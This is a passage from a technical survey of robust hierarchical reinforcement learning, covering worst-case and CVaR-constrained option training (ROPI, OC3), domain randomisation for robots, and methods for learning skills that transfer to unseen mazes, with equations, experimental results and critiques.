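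Their own guarantee requires the region the agent uses to be close to the correct one. Because the agent doesn't know the simulator's probabilities, its region may include impossible distributions, such as ones with negative probabilities. Let $b$ be the largest distance between this region and the correct one. The relative error of the learned values is at most $\gamma b / (1-\gamma(1+b))$, provided that $\gamma(1+b)$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 10% for $b = 0.01$ and 82% for $b = 0.05$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value common in robot control, the guarantee holds only if $b$ is below about 0.01.

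### Robust Options Policy Iteration

Mankowitz and colleagues use the robust Bellman equation to train options. The designer supplies an uncertainty set and a nominal model, which is the single version of the dynamics the agent acts in during training. Their algorithm, Robust Options Policy Iteration (ROPI), then repeats three steps until the options stop changing.

1. The agent runs its current options in the nominal model and records the states, actions and rewards.
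2. It evaluates the options against the worst model. For each recorded state and action, it calculates where every model in the set would have led and uses the lowest expected value.
3. It improves the options, and the rule for choosing among them, with a gradient step based on these pessimistic values.

The second step depends on the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the current estimate of a state's value and a better estimate that uses the next reward. In its robust form it is

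$$\delta = r + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - V(s)$$

A positive error raises $V(s)$ and a negative one lowers it. (The formula that Mankowitz and colleagues later print for their deep network subtracts the reward from the current estimate, but adds the discounted next-state value when it should subtract that too.) Suppose the current estimate is 10, the reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the nominal model leads to states worth 11, the ordinary error is $1 + 9.9 - 10 = 0.9$. If the worst model leads to states worth 6, the robust error is $1 + 5.4 - 10 = -3.6$, so the same step lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

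The agent never acts in the other models, but it must be able to compute their outcomes. For a pole on a cart, this only requires changing the pole's length in the equations of motion. It would be much harder for a robot arm that handles soft objects, because nobody has accurate equations for that.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that ROPI converges to a point where the gradient of the worst-case return is zero, which may be a local optimum. The proof assumes that the value estimate can represent the true optimal values. The gradient in the proof weights states by how often the agent would visit them under the worst model, but the algorithm collects its states in the nominal model. An option trained this way may therefore account correctly for an action's bad outcome but have little training in the states that follow it.

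### Longer poles and heavier arms

The experiments use two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of vertical, and earns one point per step for up to 200 steps. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm up to a given height using only a motor at the elbow, and loses one point per step for up to 500 steps.

For CartPole, Mankowitz and colleagues drew five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres from a normal distribution, for an uncertainty set of five models. For Acrobot, they drew five masses between 1 and 5 kilograms for the upper link. They trained the agent with a 0.5-metre pole and a 1-kilogram link, and tested it on poles of up to 5 metres and links of up to 5.5 kilograms, with 100 episodes for each setting.

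In the deep-learning version, Mankowitz and colleagues trained a single network on both tasks. Without options, which here are separate final layers for each task, the network kept improving at one task while getting worse at the other. With options, it solved both tasks under the nominal dynamics, but its performance fell as the dynamics moved away from the nominal model, especially in CartPole. The same network trained with the robust error solved both tasks across the whole range of dynamics.

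Robust training was unnecessary with linear features. The agent learned two options for CartPole and a straight line that divided the states between them. Each option pushed left or right with fixed probabilities regardless of the state, so neither could balance a pole alone. After ordinary training on a 0.5-metre pole, one option always pushed left and the other always pushed right, and together they balanced poles of that length and every longer length tested. Mankowitz and colleagues had not expected this, and the result persisted when they varied the learning settings.

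One proposed explanation for the options' robustness to a changed pole length is that they divide the states coarsely, with each option covering about half of them. A different pole length moves the next state a little, but that state usually stays on the same side of the boundary between options, where the same push is correct. A finely tuned deep policy may choose a different action after a small displacement, and nothing in its training ensures that this action is a good one. The explanation probably depends on the task. Pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling works for any length, and a longer pole falls more slowly, which makes it easier to balance. A coarse rule would do worse in tasks where the correct action depends on the dynamics.

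The deep result is good evidence that using a set of models helps, but weaker evidence that options or optimizing for the worst case help. Each "option" is the complete policy for one task and is activated when that task begins. No high-level policy has to choose between the two options, so the experiment does not test whether robust options work well together. The robust network also gets information about how four or five other poles behave, which the ordinary network never gets. Training on the average of the same five models might have worked equally well, but Mankowitz and colleagues did not try it.

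The tests also stay almost entirely within the range from which the models were sampled. Five samples can easily miss the worst cases in that range. If the draws are independent, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none falls in the most harmful tenth of the distribution. Larger sets of models make the calculation slower, and *ADARL* (2025), a more recent method for robust learning, notes that finding the worst model becomes considerably harder and takes more computation when the set is continuous.

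### A limit on the worst tenth

Worst-case training ignores how likely each model is. Hiraoka and colleagues object that it therefore produces overly cautious options, while training for the average can produce options that fail badly in a rare environment. A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose there are ten equally likely models and three options, with these losses:

| Option | Loss in nine models | Loss in the tenth | Average loss | Worst loss |
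|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 22 | 40 |

Choosing by the average gives option A, despite the loss of 100. Choosing by the worst case gives option B, which is the worst option in nine out of ten models. Option C is nearly as good as A on average and nearly as safe as B, but neither rule leads to it.

Hiraoka and colleagues select such options using the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over a given fraction of the worst cases. In the example, the worst tenth is the tenth model, so the CVaR is 100 for A, 30 for B and 40 for C. A designer who wants the lowest average loss among options with a CVaR of at most 50 would choose C.

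In the general problem, $C$ is the discounted sum of costs in an episode. It varies because the model varies and because of chance within each model. The agent solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\epsilon(C) \le \zeta$$

where $\theta$ now covers the intra-option policies, the termination conditions and the high-level policy. The fraction $\epsilon$ is 0.1 in the experiments, and $\zeta$ is the largest tail loss that the designer will accept.

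The CVaR is awkward to optimise because the set of worst cases changes whenever the options change. A standard result from finance removes the difficulty. Let $v$ be the threshold that the loss exceeds in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. The average loss in those cases is $v$ plus the average excess over $v$, which equals $v + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - v)]$. For any other $v$, this expression is at least as large. The agent can therefore treat $v$ as one more quantity to minimise, without working out beforehand which cases are the worst. The constraint then joins the objective as a penalty with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, which gives the Lagrangian:

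$$L(\theta, v, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda \left( v + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - v)] - \zeta \right)$$

The agent adjusts $\theta$ and $v$ to lower $L$, and adjusts $\lambda$ to raise it. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $\lambda(1 - \Pr(C \ge v)/\epsilon)$, so $v$ rises while $C \ge v$ in more than a tenth of episodes and falls while the fraction is smaller. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the tail loss is above the limit $\zeta$ and falls while it is below.

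To apply the option-critic gradients, Hiraoka and colleagues add a cost budget to the state. It starts at $v$ and decreases by the amount of each cost. If it is negative when the episode ends, the agent receives an extra cost of $\lambda/\epsilon$ times the shortfall. Because the budget is part of the state, the options can take into account how much of it remains. Hiraoka and colleagues call the whole method OC3, for option-critic with CVaR constraint.

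One limit on what OC3 can guarantee is that its penalty does not always lead to the same choice as the constraint. In the example, $L$ is lowest for A when $\lambda$ is below 0.05, for C between 0.05 and 0.8, and for B above that. The method looks for the $\lambda$ that makes the lowest $L$ as high as possible, which is 0.05, where A and C tie at 21.5. At that value, the agent could pick A one time in six and C otherwise, which gives a CVaR of exactly 50. This mixture meets the limit but still sometimes uses the option that loses 100. The difference between 21.5 and option C's 22 is called a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proposes a method for flat policies that does not require this gap to be zero.

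The theory also assumes that the environment draws its parameters independently in each state, so that averaging over models is the same as acting in a single average model. But a real floor stays equally slippery for the whole walk. If each move succeeds with probability 0.99 on half of all floors and 0.95 on the other half, the agent crosses the corridor 59% of the time on average, compared with only 54% if the probability is always 0.97. Hiraoka and colleagues also describe drawing the parameters once per episode, which is closer to reality but departs from the theory.

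The choice of loss matters too. In the corridor with drops, 18% of attempts end in a fall even on the good floor. If a fall costs 1 and anything else costs nothing, the worst tenth of episodes consists of falls on both floors, and the CVaR is 1 in either case. A limit on it cannot distinguish a good floor from a bad one. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes methods that take the worst fraction of the models instead and average over those, which would reveal the difference. (Another approach penalises the variance of the return.)

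### Three robots with uncertain bodies and floors

Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on three simulated robots with many joints. HalfCheetah and Walker2D are two-legged runners that move in a vertical plane. HopperIceBlock is a one-legged robot that has to jump over or slide across a slippery block. The uncertain parameters included torso mass and ground friction.

Each robot came in two versions. In the continuous version, the parameters followed a bell curve cut off at both ends. HalfCheetah's torso mass, for example, averaged 7 and ranged from 1 to 13. In the discrete version, the mass was 1 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1, so the rare environment differed sharply from the usual one.

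Three methods served as comparisons, all built on the same option-learning algorithm. SoftRobust minimises the average loss over the models, a comparison missing from the earlier experiments. WorstCase follows Mankowitz and colleagues and always assumes the most harmful parameters. EOOpt-0.1 trains only on the worst tenth of the sampled episodes. Every score is an average over 36 training runs with different random seeds, an unusually large number for this kind of experiment.

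In all six environments, OC3 had a lower average loss in the worst 10% of episodes than SoftRobust, which trains for average performance. Its average loss over all episodes was lower than that of WorstCase and EOOpt-0.1, which train for the worst cases. Hiraoka and colleagues had intended both improvements.

However, OC3's constraint level gave it an advantage. Hiraoka and colleagues first trained the other three methods, then set OC3's limit $\zeta$ in each environment to the best CVaR that any of them had reached. They wanted to avoid a limit so loose that any options would satisfy it. OC3 met the limit in 213 of the 216 runs, so the limits were attainable. But a designer with a new robot would have to train several other methods first or guess the limit, and the experiments do not show how OC3 performs with a poor guess.

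OC3 also beat EOOpt-0.1 on the worst-tenth measure, which EOOpt-0.1 is designed to minimise. A perfect minimiser could not lose on that measure, so OC3's objective can't explain this result. Part of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how well each one optimises. EOOpt-0.1 probably learned less from the same experience because it discards nine episodes in ten, and a better implementation of worst-case training could narrow the difference.

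In the discrete version of the hopper experiment, ground friction was usually 2.0 and occasionally 0.1. The SoftRobust hopper ran bent far forward, which helped it clear the block on normal ground but made it slip and fall on slippery ground. The OC3 hopper kept its torso upright and also got past the block on normal ground. On slippery ground it stopped in front of the block, which avoided a fall but left the task incomplete. A designer who looked only at the loss would count this as robust, but success rates for each friction level would show the failure on slippery ground.

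In HalfCheetah, OC3 learned one option for running and one for steadying the body, and used the second mainly under rare parameter values. This is some evidence that an option can specialise in difficult dynamics. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that such skills should transfer well to other tasks, but they did not test this.

### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Robust methods are often criticised as too conservative because they optimise for the worst case. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018), a method for flat policies, therefore optimises an average over the uncertainty set, and Hiraoka and colleagues take their average-case objective from it. *Robust Successor Features* objects that worst-case optimisation treats the environment as an opponent, even though changes such as a slippery floor are not deliberate attempts to make the agent fail.

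Other recent evidence favours training on the worst case. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) trains flat policies from a fixed set of recorded data, using several learned models of the dynamics. Performance fell significantly when a randomly chosen model replaced the worst one. The paper attributes this to the policy meeting adverse transitions too rarely under random choice, and so coming to depend on the more favourable models. Models learned from limited data can be wrong in the agent's favour, and training on the worst one guards against exploiting those errors. The result may not carry over to a known range of pole lengths, which involves no such errors.

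Average training can also produce overcautious policies. It usually takes the form of domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters for each training episode. *PIN-WM* (2025), which concerns robots that push objects, points out that uniform sampling can cover a far larger range than the real world does, which makes learning harder and often produces a conservative policy that performs worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across all of them, even on the nominal robot. Some of the caution therefore comes from the width of the range, whatever the training objective.

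The disagreement is partly about what the designer knows. Calculating an average or a CVaR requires a probability for each model, while finding a worst case requires only the limits of the range. In the corridor, the direct route has the better average if the probability of the good floor is above about 53%. A designer who can defend an estimate of 80% gives up a lot of average performance by planning for the worst case. A designer who doesn't know whether the probability is 30% or 80% can't use the average to justify either route.

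The average is also less reassuring when the agent will use an option many times. In the table above, option A loses 19 on average over the ten models. But a robot that matches the tenth model loses 100 at every use, so repeated use doesn't bring its average loss any closer to 19. If a loss of 100 means a broken robot, the owner will care much more about that one model than its weight in the average reflects.

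Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, object to both rules. A policy that sees only the present state must act the same way on a rough floor and a slippery one, so worst-case training gives it the best action for the worst floor, even when another action would be better on the actual floor. Recent observations and actions can help the policy infer the physical conditions. For example, if the agent pushed hard and barely moved, the load is probably heavy. Yu and colleagues therefore give the policy this recent history as input, while an adversary changes the physical parameters during training. They report better results than an existing robust method on flat agents in four simulated tasks.

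The approach of Yu and colleagues assumes that the parameters change rarely, because the agent needs time to infer them. A short option may end before the agent has learned anything useful about the floor, so the memory would have to persist from one option to the next, a problem they do not address. The first slip may also be fatal, as in the corridor with drops, and then the agent has no history to learn from. Training for the worst case remains useful in such situations.

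### When the real dynamics lie outside the set

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a robust value as a lower bound on the true value, so the agent may do better than planned but not worse. This guarantee holds only if the true dynamics lie within the uncertainty set, whose size determines how far they may differ from the estimated dynamics.

The corridor's lower bound was 36%, for moves that succeed at least 95% of the time. If moves on the real floor succeed only 90% of the time, the option succeeds 12% of the time. The designer could extend the set to 0.90, but the bound would then fall to 12% as well. In this task, extending the set only makes the high-level policy avoid the corridor more often. The corridor option itself doesn't improve, because the agent has no safer way to walk. In a richer task, a wider set can also change how the option acts, which lowers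 performance under the nominal dynamics.

Evidence on what happens beyond the training range is scarce. In one test, Hiraoka and colleagues took the trained OC3 and SoftRobust options, replaced the bell curve used in training with a uniform distribution, and widened its range step by step. OC3 did better than SoftRobust when the range was wide, but the result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the shape of the distribution changed together with its width, so even the mildest test differed from training in more than one way. Second, Hiraoka and colleagues replaced every zero or negative draw with 0.0001. If HalfCheetah's friction range doubled in width, 23% of the draws would fall below zero, and those episodes would take place on an almost frictionless floor. The test is therefore more informative about extremely low friction than about small changes from training.

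Some changes, such as a newly built wall, fall outside any reasonable uncertainty set. To include the wall, the set would have to allow a move to fail every time. If the designer doesn't know where the wall will be, the set must allow this in every cell, so in the worst case the agent can't move at all. Every option is then worth nothing, and the robust equation can't be used to choose between them. Uncertainty sets suit changes that make familiar movements somewhat less reliable, but a changed layout needs a different approach.

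### Randomised skills since 2025

Current robots with separate skills mostly rely on domain randomisation. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid robot rearranges boxes using separate skills for picking up, placing and walking. Each skill trains in simulation, where joint damping varies between 0.5 and 3.5 times its default and the centre of mass stays within 5% of its default. Training also randomises the boxes and the communication delay. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026), a controller that learns very dynamic humanoid movements, trains with ground friction between 0.10 and 1.75, up to 6 kilograms of added mass, motors at 80% to 120% of nominal strength, and a push every one to three seconds.

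The skills in *Humanoid Hanoi* are also recurrent networks, so they have a memory that carries information from one time step to the next. In principle, such a skill can infer the stiffness of the robot's joints from its recent movement, as Yu and colleagues propose, instead of using one cautious way of moving throughout. A designer could test whether these skills do this by erasing their memory during a run.

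Other recent work addresses how to choose the randomisation range. *HORIZON* (2026) starts from the finding that wider randomisation of the dynamics does not always help four-legged robots walk. It widens the physical ranges in steps during training. If a step is too large, training returns to an earlier saved version and tries a smaller one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the real robot first, so that the designer randomises only what remains uncertain.

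The theory has advanced too, though mostly for simpler problems. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists results that bound the loss between simulation and reality under uniform randomisation, and others that establish how much data the method needs in linear systems. But *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which transfers a cart-pole controller from simulation to a real device without fine-tuning, notes that all the bounds known to its authors require a finite set of actions. Robots usually choose from a continuous range of forces, which those bounds don't cover.

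Training each skill separately also does not prepare the high-level policy for changed dynamics. Both robust-option methods, by Mankowitz and colleagues and by Hiraoka and colleagues, train the rule for choosing options under the same uncertainty as the options themselves. A walking skill may learn to cope with a slippery floor but succeed less often, and the high-level policy cannot learn how much less often from the skill's own training. It needs to practise with the randomised skills, on the same range of floors, to learn when to take a detour.

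## Learning skills that ignore the training layout

A walking skill may fail after a wall is added, even far from the wall, even though the wall affects moves in only a few cells and most of the learned behaviour should still apply. The skill's policy is a network that usually receives the whole state, including the agent's coordinates and the positions of all objects in the scene. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the network's actions from depending on these numbers.

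Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, show that a policy can come to depend on the agent's absolute position even for skills that don't need it, such as "walk forward". They tested skills from METRA, a method that discovers skills without a task reward, after training the agent from the same starting point in every episode. When they moved the starting point, the same skills no longer produced the same paths, even though the agent's body and the dynamics had not changed.

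Irrelevant objects can cause the same problem. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, describe a kettle-moving skill trained only with the microwave door closed. If the door is open, the skill's behaviour may change drastically and the kettle may never reach the stove. They did not test this example, since all their experiments take place in mazes.

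Both examples suggest keeping irrelevant information out of the skill's input. It is hard to decide which information is irrelevant when no designer has labelled it.

### Skills that travel as far as possible

The kettle example is a criticism of HILP, a method for learning skills from recorded experience without rewards. Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, first train an embedding $\phi$, a network that turns each state into a point. The distance between two points should equal the temporal distance $d^*$, which is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other:

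$$d^*(s,g) = \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

To learn these distances, the agent samples a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and a goal $g$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\tau\big(\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(g)\rVert - \mathbb{1}(s \ne g) - \gamma\lVert\bar\phi(s')-\bar\phi(g)\rVert\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_\tau(x) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(x<0)|\,x^2$$

The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network. The expression inside $\ell_\tau$ is the current distance to the goal minus the sum of one step and the discounted remaining distance. It is positive when the recorded step gives a shorter route than the embedding currently implies. With $\tau = 0.9$, a positive error counts nine times as much as an equally large negative one, so the distances come to reflect the best recorded moves even if most of the recordings take indirect routes.

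In the second stage, the agent learns the skills. Each skill's latent code $z$ is a random direction of length one in the embedding, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ earns the reward

$$r(s,z,s') = \langle \phi(s') - \phi(s),\, z \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the step moves the agent along $z$ and negative when it moves the agent back. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to $\langle \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0), z\rangle$, which depends only on the first and last states. The agent therefore does best by finishing as far along $z$ as possible, by any route the training maze allows.

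Suppose the maze is a single U-shaped corridor that runs east along the top, turns south and returns west along the bottom. The shortest path between its ends passes through every cell, so the exact embedding is a straight line that orders the cells along the corridor. Moving in one direction along that line means going east at the top, south in the bend and west at the bottom. A skill trained to follow that direction has to use the agent's coordinates to choose each move. If the next maze has a dead end at the western end of the bottom row, the skill still leads the agent into it. The embedding correctly preserved the distances in the training maze, but those distances no longer hold in the new one.

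HILP was not designed for this situation, since Park, Kreiman and Levine assume that the state space and dynamics stay the same during testing. They also acknowledge that an exact embedding may not exist even in the training environment. For instance, the distance between two points is the same in both directions, but climbing a ledge may take longer than dropping from it.

### Skills copied from recordings

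Imitation offers another way to learn skills from the same recordings. Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *OPAL*, cut the recordings into segments $\tau$ of $c$ steps. An encoder $q$ reads a whole segment and turns it into a code $z$. The skill policy then has to reproduce the recorded actions from the current state and the code, while another network $\rho$ predicts the code from the segment's first state alone. The training problem is

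$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{c-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,\rho(z \mid s_0)\big)\big] \le \epsilon$$

The sum is large when the policy assigns low probability to the recorded actions. The constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It limits how much information the code can contain beyond what can be predicted from the first state, so the encoder cannot memorise each segment. After the skills are learned, a high-level policy selects a new code every $c$ steps.

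OPAL's skill policy also receives the full state, including the agent's position. But its training doesn't reward travelling far, and so doesn't encourage detours that are useful only in one maze. The policy learns short movements that recur in the recordings. However, it reproduces poor movements as faithfully as good ones, whereas HILP can search for better behaviour than most of the recordings contain.

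### Hiding the layout from the skill

Abbasfar and colleagues keep HILP's directional reward but restrict the information the skill policy receives. They decide what to leave out using bisimulation, which treats two states as alike when the same behaviour leads to alike outcomes from both. In their version, a network learns how different two states are, expressed as a distance. They train the method's four parts together on recordings of a single maze.

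The first part groups pairs of states and goals that call for the same actions. A network $\psi$ gives each pair a code and minimises

$$L_\psi = \Big( \lVert \psi(s_i,g_i) - \psi(s_j,g_j) \rVert_1 - \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert_1 - \gamma_\psi \lVert \bar\psi(s_i',g_i) - \bar\psi(s_j',g_j) \rVert_2 \Big)^2$$

The loss is zero when the distance between two pairs equals the difference between their recorded actions plus the discounted distance between the pairs one step later. Applying this rule repeatedly adds up the differences between the two action sequences. Two journeys of three steps east therefore get similar codes wherever they occur in the maze, while journeys east and north get different codes. Bisimulation methods usually compare rewards, but Abbasfar and colleagues compare actions because they want to treat pairs as alike when the agent has to do the same thing.

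The second part builds a new embedding $\phi$ from these codes:

$$L_\phi = \Big\lVert \big(\phi(s_i) - \phi(s_i')\big) - \big(\bar\psi(s_i,s_i') - \mathbb{E}_s[\bar\psi(s,s)]\big) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The loss uses only neighbouring states and makes the shift in $\phi$ from one state to the next equal to the code of that one-step journey. The subtracted term is the average code of a goal the agent has already reached. A step east has roughly the same code everywhere, so it moves the agent in roughly the same direction everywhere in the embedding. The embedding no longer stretches the U-shaped corridor into a line, so the corridor's top and bottom rows run side by side, as they do on a map. But it loses HILP's correct distances between far-apart states.

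Abbasfar and colleagues chose the subtracted term by experiment, and the choice is critical. In one set of unseen mazes, the method succeeds 66.3% of the time when they subtract the average, 0.4% when they subtract the next state's code, and 0% when they subtract the current state's code, $\psi(s_i,s_i)$. They explain that the average spreads the states out best, but they don't derive the choice, so a designer might have to search for a suitable term again in a new environment.

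The new embedding does not by itself prevent a skill from exploiting the layout. In a dead end, a skill that should move east may earn more by walking west first and going round to a longer eastward corridor. The third part therefore learns a representation $\beta$ that groups states by the effect of the same action. Let $f$ be a learned model that predicts the next state, and let $\Delta_i = \bar\phi(f(s_i,a)) - \bar\phi(s_i)$ be the shift that action $a$ causes from state $s_i$. The loss is

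$$L_\beta = \Big( \lVert \beta(s_i) - \beta(s_j) \rVert_1 - \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_1 - \gamma_\beta \lVert \bar\beta(f(s_i,a)) - \bar\beta(f(s_j,a)) \rVert_2 \Big)^2$$

Two states end up close together if the same action shifts both by the same amount and the states that follow are also alike. The model $f$ is needed because the recordings seldom show the same action taken in both states. For a four-legged robot, the result should depend much more on its leg posture, which determines what a joint movement does, than on which corridor the robot is in.

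Finally, the agent trains the skill policy $\pi(a \mid \beta(s), z)$ with HILP's reward, computed in the new embedding. The reward still depends on the full state, but the policy receives only $\beta(s)$. If the dead end looks like any other stretch of corridor in $\beta$, the policy cannot learn the detour and instead learns to walk in direction $z$.

The method is fairly sensitive to errors in $f$. With a smaller model whose squared error was about ten times higher, success in unseen mazes fell from 83.9% to 59.1%. Abbasfar and colleagues still describe the lower figure as strong performance, and it is above HILP's 44.9% in the same test.

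### Results in unseen mazes

Abbasfar and colleagues tested the skills with a point that moves in two dimensions and a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight joints. They used three kinds of recordings: "navigate" contains the journeys of a noisy expert, "stitch" contains short journeys that the agent has to combine, and "explore" contains very poor movements that cover much of the maze. Each method learned its skills in one maze. The researchers then froze the skills and trained a new high-level policy in each of three randomly generated mazes per size, for up to 500,000 steps in medium mazes and 800,000 in large ones. The agent received a reward only for reaching the goal. The flat agent used for comparison learned from scratch in each new maze.

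The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over groups of the ten published tests. The new method, USB+ATR, is named after its skill-learning part (USB) and its embedding (ATR).

| | Flat | OPAL | HILP | USB+ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate and stitch (four tests) | 0 | 13 | 31 | 87 |
| Ant, navigate and stitch (four tests) | 1 | 96 | 57 | 86 |
| Ant, explore (two tests) | 1 | 1 | 86 | 68 |
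| All ten tests | 0.6 | 44 | 52 | 83 |

USB+ATR has by far the highest overall average, but its lead comes from the point mazes. With the ant, OPAL beats it when the recordings are good, and HILP beats it on average when they are exploratory. In the large maze with exploratory recordings, HILP reaches 93% and USB+ATR only 52%. The advantage of USB+ATR for a designer who can't judge the quality of the recordings in advance is that it never fails badly, while OPAL is useless with poor recordings and HILP is mediocre with good ones.

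These exceptions also weaken the explanation at the start of this section. Both OPAL and HILP give the skill policy the agent's position, yet both transfer very well under some conditions, so access to position doesn't guarantee failure. How the policy uses position depends on the training objective and the recordings. OPAL's skills ran for only four steps at a time, so the high-level policy could correct them often. HILP may benefit from exploratory data because its skills are then trained in more varied situations, although the experiments don't isolate this effect.

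The flat agent's 0.6% is weak evidence about transfer. It may reflect the poor exploration that Nachum and colleagues found in similar tasks, and even mediocre skills would improve exploration. Comparing the three skill-learning methods is more informative because each had a high-level policy trained in the new maze.

Each published average covers only three mazes, with five runs in each, but the reported standard errors treat all 15 runs as independent. Abbasfar and colleagues also tried several values for some of their method's settings and don't say which mazes they used to choose between them.

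A person could steer the ant through an unseen maze using only the arrow keys of a keyboard, each assigned to one of four skills. This is more direct evidence about the skills because it shows that these four had the same effects in the new maze, but the demonstration used only one layout and had no comparison method.

#### Planning without further training

In a second experiment, the agent did no learning in the new maze. It received 50,000 states sampled from that maze, linked each to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and searched the resulting graph for the shortest path to the goal. It then selected skills to move along the path from one nearby point to the next. The comparison included GCIQL, a flat policy that takes the goal as an input. It used the same kind of search, but measured distances between raw states.

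In the point mazes, GCIQL succeeded 90% of the time on average and USB+ATR only 41%. Abbasfar and colleagues attribute this to the point's state having only two coordinates, which lets a search among raw states find good paths. In the four ant tests with navigate and stitch recordings, USB+ATR succeeded 66% of the time and GCIQL only 6%. An ant's raw state includes its joint angles, so two states can be close in position but far apart in the graph. The search, rather than the policy, may therefore explain part of GCIQL's failure.

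HILP reached 10% in those ant tests and never succeeded in the point mazes. It used its own planning procedure, so these figures do not measure the quality of its skills alone either.

#### Removing one component at a time

To find out which part of the method matters, Abbasfar and colleagues replaced the components separately in the large ant maze with navigate recordings. They tested each version on new tasks in the training maze and in new mazes, again with a newly trained high-level policy (success in per cent):

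| Skill policy | Embedding | Training maze | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | HILP's | 71.7 | 44.9 |
| HILP | ATR | 57.6 | 25.1 |
| USB | HILP's | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| USB | Raw state | 44.2 | 28.4 |
| USB | ATR | 66.4 | 83.9 |

Each of the two components makes HILP worse when added without the other. If only the input is restricted and HILP's embedding is kept, the agent fails to learn usable skills even in the training maze. In that embedding, a step east can point in a different direction in every corridor, so states with the same dynamics seem different and $\beta$ cannot group them.

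USB+ATR scores 17 points higher in the new mazes than in the training maze. A change of layout should not improve the skills, so the tasks in the new mazes were probably easier for this method. If they were easier for HILP as well, its drop from 71.7% to 44.9% understates the harm from the new layout. Skills trained in each new maze would have been a better baseline than scores from the training maze.

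The evidence is also limited to movement through mazes. Abbasfar and colleagues see nothing in the method that restricts it to mazes, but say that testing it on robotic manipulation would need new benchmarks. The method assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the same action from the same state always has the same result, so nobody knows how well it works on a floor where moves sometimes slip. Its embedding also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions.

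### Other ways to choose what a skill sees

The oldest solution is to let the designer choose which features a skill uses. *Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2007) distinguishes between problem-space and agent-space. Problem-space is the state description of one particular task, for example "x = 14". Agent-space is a set of features that are present in every task and always mean the same thing, such as the distance to the nearest wall on the agent's left. An option learned in agent-space can be reused in a task with different coordinates.

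In *Learning Portable Representations*, the option's initiation set, policy and termination condition all depend on the robot's own sensors. USB+ATR restricts only the policy's input. Its skills have no learned initiation set or termination condition, since they can start anywhere and run for eight steps.

In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports work from 2018 to 2021, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo replace hand-picked features with predictions. They describe a state from the agent's point of view by predicting outcomes, which are features of the environment that matter for reward and do not depend on the task. Two places in different mazes are then equivalent if the agent can expect the same outcomes from the same actions.

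They prove that this kind of description allows optimal transfer between "plannable" tasks, in which a policy that reacts to the state does no better than a fixed sequence of actions. A task with a slippery floor is usually not plannable, because the agent has to respond to each slip. Another limit is that a policy can transfer only to states whose description occurred in the old task. Vereecken and colleagues therefore learn several skills from demonstrations, so that together the skills cover more of the new task. They report that these skills considerably speed up learning in unseen tasks.

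#### Removing the global context

Park, Oh and colleagues, who showed that METRA's skills depend on the starting point, propose a remedy called GenDa. METRA learns an embedding $\phi$ that captures temporal distances, much as HILP does, so $\phi$ contains a lot of information about where the agent is. GenDa keeps this information for the reward but removes it from the skill's input. An encoder produces a second representation $\ell$ that maximises

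$$I(\ell; s) - I(\ell; \phi(s))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term asks $\ell$ to describe the state, and the second penalises whatever $\phi$ already describes. In practice, a decoder has to reconstruct the state from $\ell$ and $\phi(s)$ together, so $\ell$ needs to supply only what is missing, such as the posture of the body.

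When a simulated humanoid used frozen skills under a new high-level policy and always started from the same place, it reached random goals 83% of the time with GenDa's skills and 52% with METRA's. When the starting place was also random, the success rates were 68% and 4%. In the harder of two mazes, GenDa's success rate was 41% and METRA's was 0%. GenDa also changes how the agent learns from stored experience, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the new input. A version of GenDa without the new input did badly from random starts even though its skills had covered a large area in training, which supports the idea that position caused the failures.

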